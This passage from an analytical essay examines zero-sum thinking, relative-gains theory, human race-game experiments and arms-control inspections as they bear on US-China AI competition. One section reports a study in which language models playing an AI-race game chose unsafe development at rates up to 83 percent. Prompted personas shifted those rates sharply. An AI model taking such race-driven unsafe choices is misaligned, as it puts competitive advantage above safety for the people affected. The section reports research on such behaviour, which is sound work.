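People who agreed with one of the four statements were more likely to agree with the others, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.57. Chinoy and colleagues combined the four answers into an index from 0 to 1 using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures what the answers have in common. This sum accounted for more than half of the variation in the answers. A simple average gave almost the same results.

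The index measures a general tendency, but a person can see a particular contest quite differently. Democrats saw ethnic groups, trade and income in more zero-sum terms than Republicans did, while Republicans saw citizenship in more zero-sum terms. The statement about trade is the closest to AI competition.

Another limitation of the index is that it groups people who think a contest destroys value with those who think it only moves value from one side to the other. Rivals have something to agree on only under the first view, so a survey about AI would need to distinguish the two.

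Zero-sum thinking seems to come partly from experience. People whose families had risen further up the income ladder scored lower on it, as did immigrants and, to a lesser extent, their children and grandchildren. Black Americans scored highest on average, and those with enslaved ancestors scored higher still. In data from 72 countries, people who had lived through faster economic growth in their first 20 years also showed less zero-sum thinking. These associations fit the idea that people generalise from their own and their families' experience, but don't prove it.

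### Can a zero-sum outlook change behaviour?

Balietti and Marino-Fages (2026), in *Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders*, tested this with 2,116 British adults in August 2024. They asked half to recall a time in their education or work when someone could succeed only if someone else lost out. The other half recalled a time when several people could succeed without harming each other. All the participants then imagined being a neighbourhood leader, the head of a technology company and a government official dealing with trade, and chose what to do in each role from options worded to fit the view they had been given.

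The exercise modestly raised the zero-sum group's average score on a scale of zero-sum beliefs, by a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants then decided whether to give some of a £1 bonus to a charity fighting poverty abroad. Among the 1,050 people who received no other information, 83.1 percent of the positive-sum group gave something, compared with 76.3 percent of the zero-sum group.

The average gift fell only from 54p to 51p, which could easily be due to chance. A change in the amount was hard to detect because the slider started at 50p and many people left it there. Balietti and Marino-Fages also asked about redistribution between countries, an international body to reduce inequality, globalisation and migration. Support for all four was 2 to 3 percent lower in the zero-sum group, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

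Because both groups did a version of the exercise, the experiment cannot show which version caused the difference between them. Thinking about rivalry may have made people less generous, which would be a reason to avoid hostile talk about AI. Or thinking about shared success may have made them more generous, which would be a reason to give people working on AI examples of successful cooperation.

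The effect disappeared among the other half of the participants, whom Balietti and Marino-Fages told where their household ranked in the world income distribution. About 85 percent of all participants had underestimated their rank. Roughly 80 percent of those told their rank gave something, whichever memory they had recalled. A relevant fact about their own position seems to have influenced them more than a general idea about how the world works.

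The experiment also shows why correlations can mislead. Participants with stronger zero-sum views were more likely to say they supported global redistribution, yet encouraging zero-sum views made people less likely to give. A poll might find that zero-sum thinkers favour an AI race, but that would not prove that changing their outlook would change which policy they favour. Giving to charity also differs from a contest between rivals, because the donors did not have to guess what anyone else would do or risk losing something if they guessed wrong.

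### Messages about an AI arms race

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested arguments about AI rivalry in a survey experiment, published in 2019 in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. They told all the American respondents that analysts believed a U.S.-China AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a National Security Council official and argued for heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could lead to catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

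Respondents then said how much they agreed with two policies. One was to invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was to work hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

On average, people weakly agreed with both military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was only −0.05, so support for one barely predicted support for the other. If most respondents had seen the policies as alternatives, the correlation would have been strongly negative. Some may not have noticed the conflict, and others may have thought that a country should build up its strength while it negotiates, which is a consistent position.

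Only the article quoting Musk had a detectable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. Hawking's warning about the same danger had no detectable effect, so the risk of war cannot be the whole explanation. The speaker or the appeal to common humanity may have made the difference. Three articles and two policies make six comparisons, so a single effect could also be a fluke. Musk has since founded an AI company and become a much more partisan figure, so the same article might work differently today.

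Even the respondents who read no article had already heard that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment can't show how the idea of a race affects people who have not yet accepted it.

GovAI also asked how likely it was that the two countries could cooperate on various problems. The average answers ranged from 40 percent for preventing AI surveillance that violates privacy to 48 percent for making AI systems act in line with human values. These are close to the 50 percent threshold in the assurance game, where a small change in trust can change the best choice. But the question was about whether cooperation was possible in general, not whether China would keep a particular promise.

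### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of people run rival companies in the race described earlier, where unsafe development is faster. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. The prize of 100 units was worth £2.

The winner could lose all its earnings. The chance of this was the share of its choices that were unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk, so a winner that chose unsafe development half the time under a 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent risk. The loser did not face this risk, no matter how many unsafe choices it had made.

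Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to develop more safely under a maximum risk of 90 percent than under 60 percent. They also expected unsafe choices to depend on people's willingness to take risks, which they measured by asking each participant to choose one of six gambles. Neither prediction came true. They later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 percent. The table covers the 338 people in the main analysis and counts choices from the second round on.

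| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Participants from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 43% |

The 10 percent group acted somewhat less safely than the others. But the three groups took part at different times and differed greatly in their mix of nationalities. After controlling for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences between the risk levels were no longer statistically significant.

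The payoffs help explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. A high maximum is a serious threat only to a player who is unsafe much of the time. If both players are always safe in a nine-round race, they tie and each gets 59 units. If one of them makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins the whole prize, and its expected payoff is 109 units under a 10 percent maximum, 103 under 60 percent and still 99 under 90 percent.

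After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was whether the rival had just made one. In a simple analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice, enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 70 percent. In the kind of analysis they had registered in advance, which gives each pair its own baseline, the association was weaker and just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

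The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has less support. When both players had been safe in the previous round, the one who was behind was more likely to choose unsafe development. This result was barely significant when the analysis included players' first-round choices (p = 0.048) and not significant when it left them out (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those who were ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. That may be because unsafe choices put players ahead, so the leaders include many who were inclined to take risks from the start.

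It is also unclear whether people who copied an unsafe rival did so out of fear or to win more money. Suppose a rival makes one unsafe choice in a nine-round race with a 90 percent maximum. A player who always stays safe loses the race and gets 8.6 units, while a player who also makes one unsafe choice ties and has an expected payoff of 54 units. The payoffs therefore gave even a player who felt no fear a good reason to match the rival.

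The prize was the same in every group, and no one shared it with the loser or developed technology without a rival. The experiment therefore can't show that competition caused the unsafe choices, although Fernández Domingos and Han recommend reducing competitive pressure. To test that advice, they would have to vary the prize and keep the risk the same.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game. The models' average share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 22 percent and its Claude Opus 5 averaged 33 percent, while people averaged 56 percent.

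GPT-5.4-nano came close to people's average, at 54 percent, but it played differently. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next choice from the state of the race. The rival's last move accounted for 48 percent of the information it used to predict people's choices, compared with 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. People also varied much more from one player to the next than most of the language models did from one race to the next.

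Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most daring raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models that Pham and colleagues tested this way. People's own attitudes to risk made almost no difference, but those were existing traits rather than instructions to play a part. Pham and colleagues also wrote a prompt in which the executive believed that rivals could gain only at each other's expense. This prompt would test zero-sum belief directly, but they report no results for it.

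A language model can also make plausible choices without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. It answered 97 percent of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22 percent of those about how a move would change the state of the race and 17 percent of those about expected payoffs. When they replaced the words for safe and unsafe with the letters P and Q, its choices depended on which letter meant safe. They did not give this test to the seven models they compared with people, and larger models may well do better.

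These results are a reason for caution when using language models to simulate a crisis. If a government asked two models how a rival would respond in the same game, one might predict a peaceful response and the other a race.

### From small stakes to governments

Raising the small payments would probably not change the results much. On the American television show *Friend or Foe?*, 630 contestants played a close variant of the prisoner's dilemma for an average of $2,800 a game. About 55 percent cooperated when the stakes were below $3,000, and almost the same share did when they were higher. But these results don't show how people behave when they think their country's survival is at risk.

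A bigger difference is in the players' situations. Students in the Wall Street Game had little to go on except the game's name when they made their first choice. Governments and companies have analysts, past dealings with each other and time to reconsider. They also make decisions in groups, whose members may correct each other's mistakes or share them. Their leaders have succeeded in competitive careers and may be quicker than most people to see a contest as zero-sum.

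None of these experiments combines a shared hazard with different beliefs about the contest. Experimenters could test the combination in an AI-race game where one player's accident wipes out both players' winnings. They could describe the same race to some pairs as a struggle for dominance and to others as a joint problem. A player who feared for everyone's winnings might be more careful, or might race to keep a more reckless rival from winning.

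The size of the effects is therefore a poor guide to what governments or AI companies would do, but the mechanism behind them is more likely to apply. A game's name had the most influence when players had to guess each other's choices, and none when they could see those choices. If the same is true of AI developers, talk of a race will do the most harm where they can't see each other's progress, and better verification would protect an agreement from hostile speeches as well as from cheating.

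## Do rivals refuse trade deals that help the other side more?

Trade talks show how governments respond to real deals with their rivals, which experiments with students can't. A trade deal usually makes both countries richer, but seldom by the same amount. If governments reject such deals whenever the other side would gain more, an AI agreement will have to benefit both sides about equally.

Political scientists debated this question in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A state's absolute gain from an agreement is what it gains regardless of what others gain, while its relative gain is how much more or less it gains than its partner. Neoliberal institutionalists held that states mainly seek absolute gains and that international institutions can help them cooperate by exposing cheating. Realists, who stress that no world government protects states from each other, replied that even an honest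 partner becomes dangerous if a deal makes it grow stronger faster than the other side.

### Grieco and the Tokyo Round

Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made the best-known version of the realist reply. He called states "defensive positionalists", meaning they mainly want to avoid falling behind. If a state would gain V from a deal and its partner would gain W, the state values the deal at V − k(W − V), where k is how much it minds the gap. Suppose the United States would gain 2 from a deal and China would gain 3. If k is 1, the United States values the deal at 1 and signs. If k is 3, it values the deal at −1 and refuses, even though signing would make it richer.

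Grieco expected k to be higher between adversaries than allies, in security than in economics, and for a state that is losing ground. He also expected it to rise when a state can easily turn its gains into power. Most of these conditions hold for the United States and China in AI.

His evidence came from the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of 1973 to 1979. Besides cutting tariffs, the negotiators wrote codes against less visible barriers to trade. A World Bank paper summarises several of them. In one, governments agreed not to use technical standards to obstruct imports. Another replaced their differing methods of valuing goods at customs with a uniform system.

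In his 1990 book *Cooperation among Nations*, Grieco examined how the United States and the European Community carried out these codes. He concluded that worries about who would gain more explained the uneven results better than fear of cheating did. The two sides were allies that had long traded with each other, so institutions should have easily helped them cooperate. If concern about relative gains limited cooperation even between allies, it should matter more between enemies.

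But a refusal can have other causes. A government that keeps foreign companies out of its public contracts may fear that the foreigners will grow strong, or it may be protecting its own companies from losses. To separate the two motives, a researcher would need a case where the government's own gain stayed the same and only its partner's gain changed.

Relative gains also seem unnecessary to explain the tariff cuts made in the same talks. In *Game Modelling the Tokyo Round of Tariff Negotiations*, Baldwin and Clarke used real trade and tariff data to build a model in which the United States and the European Community each cared only about its own welfare. They found that the model could closely track what the negotiators decided. The less efficient tariffs that followed came from political decisions that governments made on their own.

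### How an assurance game turns into a zero-sum game

In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, Snidal (1991) asked how much it would matter if states did care about relative gains. The assurance game described earlier can illustrate his answer. Suppose each side values an outcome at its own payoff minus r times its rival's payoff. At r = 0 it ignores its rival's payoff, and at r = 1 it dislikes a rival's gain as much as it likes its own. This r plays the same role as the "rivalry coefficient" in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*.

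| Outcome | Own payoff | Rival's payoff | Value | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 − 4r | 3.2 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Races alone | 3 | 1 | 3 − r | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 | 2 − 2r | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Restrains alone | 1 | 3 | 1 − 3r | 0.4 | −0.5 | −2 |

Racing alone is better than mutual restraint when 3 − r is greater than 4 − 4r, which means r is above 1/3. If the rival races, racing is better for any positive r, because 2 − 2r is greater than 1 − 3r. So when r is above 1/3, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If r is also below 1, both sides still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

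At r = 1 the game is strictly zero-sum, and its payoffs of 0, 2, 0 and −2 match those given earlier for a zero-sum game. Above 1 it becomes a deadlock, because each side would rather both race than both hold back. The technology, the dangers and the profits stay the same as r rises, and only the players' attitude to each other changes.

A milder concern for relative gains can also prevent restraint, because it raises how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. The required confidence is (1 + r)/(2 − 2r), which rises from 50 percent at r = 0 to 61 percent at 0.1, 75 percent at 0.2 and 93 percent at 0.3. Two governments could therefore both prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome and still race, because each cares a little about relative gains and isn't quite sure the other will hold back.

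Snidal finds that relative gains matter much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the two sides hold back only because each threatens to race later if the other cheats. Any increase in r weakens that threat. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs used earlier, it works only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent when r is 0 and at least 80 percent when r is 0.5. In the assurance game, by contrast, two sides that fully trust each other need no threats until r reaches 1/3.

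Grieco's formula leads to the same games, with k = 1/2 corresponding to r = 1/3. However large k becomes, r stays below 1, so a state that follows his formula is never in a strictly zero-sum contest.

His formula also adds as much for getting ahead as it subtracts for falling behind, which fits poorly with his description of states as defensive. Suppose instead that a state subtracts k times the gap only when its rival gets more. Racing alone is then still worth 3 and mutual restraint 4, so the game remains an assurance game however large k is. Restraining alone gets worse as k rises, so the state has to be surer that its rival will also show restraint, 75 percent sure at k = 1 and 90 percent at k = 4. A treaty with good enough safeguards could therefore satisfy a government that only fears being overtaken, but not one that values dominance for its own sake highly enough.

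### Do more countries make agreement easier?

Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose the United States gives its rivals' gains a total weight of 0.8. If China is the only rival, a deal worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China has a value of 2 − (0.8 × 3), or −0.4, and the United States refuses it. If there are four rivals with equal weights, China's weight is only 0.2, so the same deal has a value of 2 − (0.2 × 3), or 1.4, and the United States accepts it.

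Refusing a deal can even hurt a state's relative position. If China made the same deal with another of the four rivals, the two would gain 5 points between them, and the United States would count that as a loss of 1. A state that cares about its rank therefore has a reason to join a deal before someone else does. France and Germany used this pressure in the 1980s. When talks with Britain on the Single European Act stalled, they raised the prospect of a free trade area of their own.

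Adding countries helps less if a state worries mainly about one of them. If Washington gave China a weight of 0.7 and divided the remaining 0.1 among everyone else, it would still value the deal at −0.1 and refuse it.

By this test, AI competition between states is close to a two-player contest. American and Chinese companies control most of the world's AI computing power, and American officials who talk of losing the race mean losing it to China. Other countries buy AI, supply parts of the industry and write rules for it, but few people in Washington or Beijing fear that any of them will take the lead. Snidal accepts that relative gains may affect who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate. The contest between companies has more players, so it matters less to each company if a deal helps one rival slightly more.

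A safety agreement also differs from a trade deal between two partners because a country that broke it would pull ahead of all the others at once. Suppose many countries promise to hold back, and each compares itself with the average of the others. If one races, it gets 3 and the rest get 1, so the average rival gets 1, as in the two-player game. Racing alone therefore still becomes attractive when r exceeds 1/3, however many countries have signed. A larger membership doesn't make the pact more resistant to rivalry, and it means more governments might cheat.

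### When can a state turn wealth into force?

Robert Powell, another political scientist, explained why states might care about relative gains. He started with states that want only to be better off themselves, and argued that they act as if they cared about who gains more when a state can easily turn an advantage into force.

In a simple example, two states each have wealth of 10. A deal would add 1 to one and 4 to the other, leaving them with 11 and 14. The richer state could then attack, with a 65 percent chance of taking everything. If war costs each side 1, the richer state can expect 15.25 from war and 14 from peace, so it attacks. The poorer state foresees that it could then expect only 7.75, so it rejects the deal.

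Now suppose each side would lose 5 by fighting a war. The richer state can expect only 11.25 from attacking, so it prefers peace. The poorer state accepts the deal and ends up with 11 instead of 10. It has the same goals in both cases and never wishes its rival harm. It rejects the deal in the first case but accepts it in the second because the losses from war have changed.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), a post for students of international relations, uses Powell's work to argue that both schools mistook an effect for a cause by debating whether states care about relative gains instead of asking what makes them care. The post adds that the prisoner's dilemma stops being the right model once either side can destroy the other, since there may be no later round to retaliate in.

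For AI, Powell's argument suggests looking at leaders' military forecasts rather than their attitudes. If superintelligence could let a state disarm a nuclear power with few losses, even a small imbalance in an AI agreement could be dangerous. If nuclear weapons still made an attack devastating for the attacker, either Washington or Beijing could accept an agreement that helped the other more. Leaders also have to predict the other side's thinking. In the example, the poorer state has to judge whether the richer one believes that war would do it little harm, and it may reject a good deal because it guesses wrong.

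The same post also makes the broader claim that every division of a good is zero-sum, because better terms for one side are worse terms for the other. It cites the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a status quo that favoured China, and treats any later goodwill as separate from the deal. Dividing the land is zero-sum, but governments compare an agreement with having no agreement. If both value a quiet border more than the disputed territory, the agreement as a whole leaves both better off. Two AI powers could likewise argue bitterly over who gives up more computing power while both gain from a lower risk of disaster.

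In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist case instead of answering it. He found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other important reasons for states to watch relative gains. Snidal replied with another proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, and said this proof did not depend on the assumptions Grieco disliked. Powell defended the value of trying different assumptions about what states want and what constrains them.

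### Failing to agree on the shares

Fearon (1998) argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that unequal gains can block a deal that would benefit both states only if two conditions hold. The state that gains more must be unable to commit to not using its new strength to extract further concessions. The two states must also be unable to divide the gains in a way that preserves the balance of power.

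The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose again that a deal is worth 2 to the United States and 3 to China, and that r is 0.8 on both sides. The United States values the deal at −0.4 and refuses. If China transfers 0.5 to the United States, each side gets 2.5 and values the deal at 0.5, so both sign. Equal shares satisfy both sides at any r below 1. Grieco answered that real states sometimes do receive unequal gains. Fearon objects that this doesn't explain when or why states would fail to even out the gains.

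He suggests two explanations. States may fail to agree on how to divide the gains, or they may be so risk-averse and so unsure who will gain more that they prefer no deal to any division. The second explanation fits AI well, because nobody can predict with much confidence how a year's delay would change the balance between the United States and China.

The first possibility means that a failed negotiation is poor evidence of zero-sum thinking. Two states may both want a deal and not care about rank, yet still spend years holding out for better terms. For this reason, Fearon objects to analysing cooperation only with games in which each side has two choices. Governments usually have to bargain over which of many possible treaties to sign before they face the temptation to cheat.

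His model shows how the two stages can work against each other. Suppose an agreement would produce benefits of 1 a year, which the states can split 60–40 in favour of either, and each state loses 0.1 a year until they agree. A standoff in which each waits for the other to give way lasts two years on average if both discount future benefits at 10 percent a year, and four years if they discount them at 5 percent. States that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement because they have more to lose from retaliation, but they also bargain harder because they have more to gain from good terms.

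A permanent AI treaty could therefore be harder to negotiate than a temporary one, even between governments that would comply with either. In other areas, Fearon observes that territorial settlements, which governments expect to last, often follow long and costly stalemates, while states quickly agree on short-term matters such as a joint intervention in currency markets.

Fearon's later model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) shows that a military advantage can matter even if no state uses it in a war, because arms also influence how states settle disputes. States can agree to limit their arms, but if they cut too far, one of them will be tempted to attack. Paying for deterrence also makes peace less attractive to the state that pays, which makes its rival less secure and so more heavily armed.

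### How the United States treated Japan and China

The US government has worried about an ally's gains as well as a rival's. Japan had relied on the United States for its security since 1945, but its growing industrial power seemed to threaten American economic dominance. One dispute was over the FSX, a fighter jet that the two countries were to develop together. Americans worried that Japan wanted to build its own military aircraft and stop buying American F-15s.

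American companies would have lost sales if Japan had stopped buying the F-15, so the dispute doesn't show whether Americans minded Japan's gain or their own loss.

Trade between the United States and China is a much larger test. Washington followed a policy of engagement for decades, during which both economies benefited but China's grew faster. A government that refused every unequal gain would have stopped far sooner. According to *Instinctive Commercial Peace Theorists* (Bulman 2022), the Trump administration began a trade war in 2018 and eventually put tariffs on nearly half of imports from China. China retaliated with tariffs on more than half of its imports from the United States. The Biden administration kept the American tariffs.

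The timing fits Grieco's expectation that a state minds unequal gains more as its lead shrinks. It also fits concern about jobs and wages at home, which has nothing to do with rank. Economists had found that Chinese imports eliminated jobs and held down wages in the American communities most exposed to them, and many of the affected voters lived in swing states. Trump's complaints about unfair trade appealed to both concerns, so we can't tell from the tariffs alone which mattered more.

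### What do citizens want from trade?

Survey experiments can separate motives that are hard to tell apart in policy. Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger (2022), in *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation*, ran parallel experiments with about 1,900 Americans and 2,500 Chinese people in the winter of 2020–21. All participants read that their government was considering a trade agreement with another country. Some also saw a forecast, with a graph, of how the two economies would compare by 2030. All participants then rated the agreement from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

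| What participants read about the future | Americans' average support | Chinese participants' average support |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Their country would fall behind an unnamed partner | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| China would overtake the United States | 0.1 | 28% below the score of those who read nothing |

Other participants read that their own country was rising. Americans read that the United States would widen its lead over an unnamed partner, and Chinese participants read that China would overtake one. Neither forecast changed support by a statistically significant amount. The prospect of decline reduced support in both countries. In the United States, it reduced support among Democrats, Republicans and independents, but least among Democrats. The published version, *Great power dynamics and international economic cooperation* (2024), concludes that citizens of a rising power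 support trade with a rival more than citizens of a declining one do.

Fear of decline can't explain all of the large American reaction to China. Chinese participants also became less willing to trade when they read that the partner was the United States, even though they had just learned that China was winning. The name of a disliked country probably lowered support in both samples, on top of any fear of decline.

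The forecasts also described the two economies as a whole, not how the agreement would divide its benefits. Some Americans may have assumed that an agreement with a stronger partner would make them poorer, which would be a worry about absolute gains. When Nguyen and colleagues analysed the reasons for the change, they found that people who read about decline expected their country to lose from the international order. That expectation could reflect a worry about either absolute or relative gains.

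Nguyen and colleagues report that when Yeung and Quek (2022) offered Americans deals that benefited both the United States and China, participants preferred the United States to gain more. They did not favour a wider gap when the United States won and the other country lost.

Diana Mutz and Eunji Kim (2017) also varied which countries would gain or lose from a trade policy. They found that Americans cared more about their own country's gains than about the total, and that some would give up part of their own gain to stay ahead of an outside group. Among people who saw countries as strongly competitive, some preferred a policy that helped Americans and hurt foreigners over one that helped both. This preference is close to zero-sum belief, but only part of the public showed it.

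Not everyone who dislikes an unequal deal wants to be ahead. *Motivations for choice the salience of relative gains in international politics* reports that people's concern for relative gains varied with their beliefs, their opponent and the situation, and that many aimed for fair shares instead. A negotiator who offers equal terms would therefore satisfy someone who wants fairness, but not someone who wants to win.

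Fear of war seems to have had the opposite effect from fear of decline. In late 2021, Bulman surveyed two groups of about 1,000 Americans each, one of them nationally representative. He expected that people worried about security might want either less trade with China, because trade pays for its army, or more, because countries that trade have more to lose by fighting. People who feared conflict with China, or who thought a new Cold War had begun, were more likely to say that their support for the tariffs had fallen since 2018, which fits the second possibility.

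Bulman asked some people in the less representative group to read an argument that trade reduces the risk of war. Reading it lowered their support for the trade war, except among those already worried about security, who seem to have believed the argument beforehand. The main result is weaker evidence because it relies on people's memory of what they thought three years earlier. People who had turned against the tariffs for other reasons might also have become more likely to call the relationship dangerous.

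The two sets of findings are compatible because a forecast that a country will be overtaken draws attention to its rank, while the thought of a war draws attention to a loss that both countries would share. If opinion about AI works the same way, warnings that China is catching up would reduce support for an agreement, and warnings about a shared hazard, which often appear in the same speech, could increase it.

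### Why trade deals may be easier

Trade negotiators usually expect to meet again. Most of the large trade agreements of the late twentieth century came from successive rounds of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. Fearon argues that such a standing forum helps states agree on terms as well as detect cheating. Earlier rounds set precedents for dividing gains, and a country that loses on one issue can win on another. A breakdown is also more embarrassing because it seems to threaten the whole system. During deadlocks in GATT rounds, the business press regularly warned that world trade rules might collapse.

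AI has no such history of negotiating rounds, so the first serious agreement would have few precedents. The negotiators would also have fewer concessions that are easy to exchange. In trade talks, one country can cut its tariff on steel in return for a cut on wheat, and both can measure the cuts in percentages. If two countries agree to slow down the same kind of AI research, each gives up something similar, and neither knows how much the other's concession is worth. They could also bargain over other issues, such as access to advanced chips, but the value of a chip also depends on who is ahead.

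The largest difference is that trade losses are usually reversible. If a country breaks a tariff agreement for six months, its partner can impose tariffs in return, and trade can go back to roughly its old pattern once both remove them. China could still retaliate against American tariffs in 2018, even though the way the two countries had split the gains from trade over decades had changed the balance between them. This strategy of answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating is called tit-for-tat.

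Fearon points out that tit-for-tat can fail when present gains change the future balance of power, because the injured side may no longer be able to punish the cheat. If one country spent six months secretly training a much better AI, its rival could end the agreement and start racing again, but it might never catch up, especially if AI had begun to speed up its own development. If the rival couldn't catch up, its threat to end the agreement would do little to prevent cheating.

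Some AI agreements avoid that risk. If two governments promised to tell each other about accidents, either could stop as soon as the other did, without having fallen behind in AI development. They could use such agreements to build precedents before trying anything harder to undo. A long halt in training frontier models would carry the risk, because a government that cheated could gain a lead its rival could not close.

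## What made arms control possible between enemies?

Governments that negotiate over weapons have always had to worry that a rival would cheat and gain a lead they could not close. *Enemies in Agreement* (Vaynman, 2026) still counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states. Some of the signatories were bitter enemies, so their agreements are evidence about whether rivals can limit a contest they still see as zero-sum.

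### A common interest in avoiding war and waste

In 1961 the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin defined arms control as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, limits the damage if war comes, or cuts the cost of preparing for it. Most scholars still use this definition. Two states can want all of this while remaining enemies. For example, if each has missiles that could destroy the other's on the ground, both have a reason to shoot first in a crisis, and removing that reason would make both safer.

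The idea that enemies could share interests in military policy was surprising at the time. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis recalls that even hard-line Americans of the 1950s would negotiate with the Soviet Union on some subjects, but most people thought the two countries' interests clashed most sharply in military policy. In *The strategy of conflict*, Schelling describes a former British defence minister who knew that enemies could have common interests but had assumed these were separate from the conflict. He learned from the book that a conflict could itself be non-zero-sum.

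Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, gives many reasons why war is not zero-sum. It kills people on both sides, weakens both against other countries, and can destroy the governments that wage it, as it did the monarchies of 1914. Some parts of a war are zero-sum, such as the contest between codemakers and codebreakers. But Schelling thought that only a stubborn belief could make a whole war look zero-sum, and that people who held this belief would fight as if it were true.

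Enemies can act on a common interest while remaining hostile. In the Second World War, both sides refrained from using poison gas in battle while trying to destroy each other. Jervis uses this example, but warns that one side may have misjudged its own interests.

### Why inspections can block an agreement

Rival states may fail to agree to arm less, even when both would save money, because each fears the other will cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state could remove this fear by letting its rival inspect its arms, and uses a model to explain why states so often refuse.

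In the model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to prevent it. Suppose, for example, they are dividing something worth 100. If they enter a war or an arms race, the inspecting state gets 60, the inspected state gets 30, and they waste 10. If the inspected state arms first, it gets 70. Each attempt to arm reduces its payoff by 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success.

A secret attempt is then worth 3 points to the inspected state, because it has a 10 percent chance of gaining 40 points and uses up 1 point. To deter it, the inspecting state can offer up to 10 points, the amount that an agreement saves. The inspected state loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, or if the attempt fails and inspectors detect it. Inspectors therefore need at least a 22 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If each attempt had a 20 percent chance of success, they would need about a 62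 percent chance.

But inspectors also learn where the air defences are and which units are short of ammunition, which makes war more attractive to the state that sent them. The inspected state can always expel them and arm openly, which is worth 33 points to it (a 10 percent chance of 70 and a 90 percent chance of 30, minus 1). It won't accept less than that in an agreement, so the inspecting state can get at most 67 of the 100 points. If inspections detect 40 percent of failed attempts and raise the inspecting state's payoff from war from 60 to 62, the two states can still agree. They can't agree if inspections raise that payoff to 70, because the inspecting state would then expect more from war than the 67 points it could get from an agreement.

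Under an arms control agreement, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating but not enough to encourage an attack. If satellites and spies can detect cheating well enough, the states need no inspectors. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, two states could always reach an agreement, even if their aims were hostile and cheating was very tempting. They would not need to trust each other, because each would notice cheating as soon as it began.

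The two states would still have to value what the agreement saves. If each counted every point its rival gained as a point lost, splitting the 10 points equally would leave both where they started. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this kind of zero-sum thinking. It can therefore show that distrust need not prevent an agreement, but it can't show that beliefs about the contest don't matter.

### When inspectors look like spies

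After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to Iraq to make sure it gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Coe and Vaynman report that Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so anyone who inspected it would learn how to reach him. This was a real danger because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams.

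Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to Saddam's palaces or to sites connected with his security, which is good evidence that he feared for his life. American officials mostly concluded that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

Coe and Vaynman think that Iraq would otherwise have accepted even the most intrusive inspections and the war would not have happened. Their evidence does not fully support this, because they also report that Saddam planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, which gave him a separate reason to resist permanent inspections.

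Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit their largest warships without any inspections, in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and reporters could see it. The same governments never agreed on limits for armies or aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military production and conscription could quickly expand an army.

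France wanted inspectors to check such limits, but Britain refused. The Admiralty admitted that some of Britain's military stocks were dangerously low, and that this was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Britain was hiding this from France as well as from possible enemies, because it had promised to defend France if Germany attacked, and inspections would have shown the French how little that promise was worth.

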